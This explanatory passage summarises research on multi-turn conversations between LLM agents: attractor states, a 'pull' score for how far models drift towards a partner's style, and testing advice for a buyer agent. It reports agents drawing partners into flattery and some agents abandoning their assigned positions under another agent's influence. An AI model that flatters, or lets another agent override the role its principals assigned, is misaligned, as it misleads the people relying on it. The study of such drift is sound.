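Other agents can change a model's behaviour even when they don't press it for anything. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns with no human involved. One agent was assigned the role of supporter and the other opponent. Some pairs ran on the same model and others on different models.

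The researchers converted every message into an embedding and removed the part that reflected the topic. Debates between two copies of a model began in much the same place but ended in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. The researchers call these regions attractors, the mathematical term for states that a system tends to settle into. The regions stayed distinct when the agents had no side to defend, so they don't depend on the assigned roles.

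When different models met, each usually moved towards the other's region. The researchers measured this movement for every model:

> pull = movement towards the partner's usual ending ÷ distance between the two usual endings

A score of 0 means a model ended where it would have ended with a copy of itself, and a score of 1 means it moved all the way to its partner's usual ending. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. The models also moved in directions unrelated to their partner's usual ending, so the score measures only part of the change.

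Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners started to do the same. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite drew their partners towards flattery. Some assigned opinions also shifted, according to a questionnaire that the agents answered after each turn. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral, and some GPT agents assigned to oppose a position became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive stance throughout.

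The best-known attractor was observed in Claude Opus 4. Ko and Geiping recount that, according to Anthropic in 2025, more than 90 per cent of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to little more than symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy answered the other's warmth with slightly more warmth. Two conflict-averse agents might apologise more and more in the same way, although Ko and Geiping did not assign personality traits.

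Testing the furniture buyer against a supplier that runs on the same model could therefore mislead its developer. If both agents become more and more polite, the cause may be the model's attractor rather than the buyer's shyness. The developer should also test the buyer against suppliers that run on other models, since a buyer that seems timid with one supplier may pick up a bolder manner from another. With each supplier, the developer should run the talks both with and without the trait instruction.
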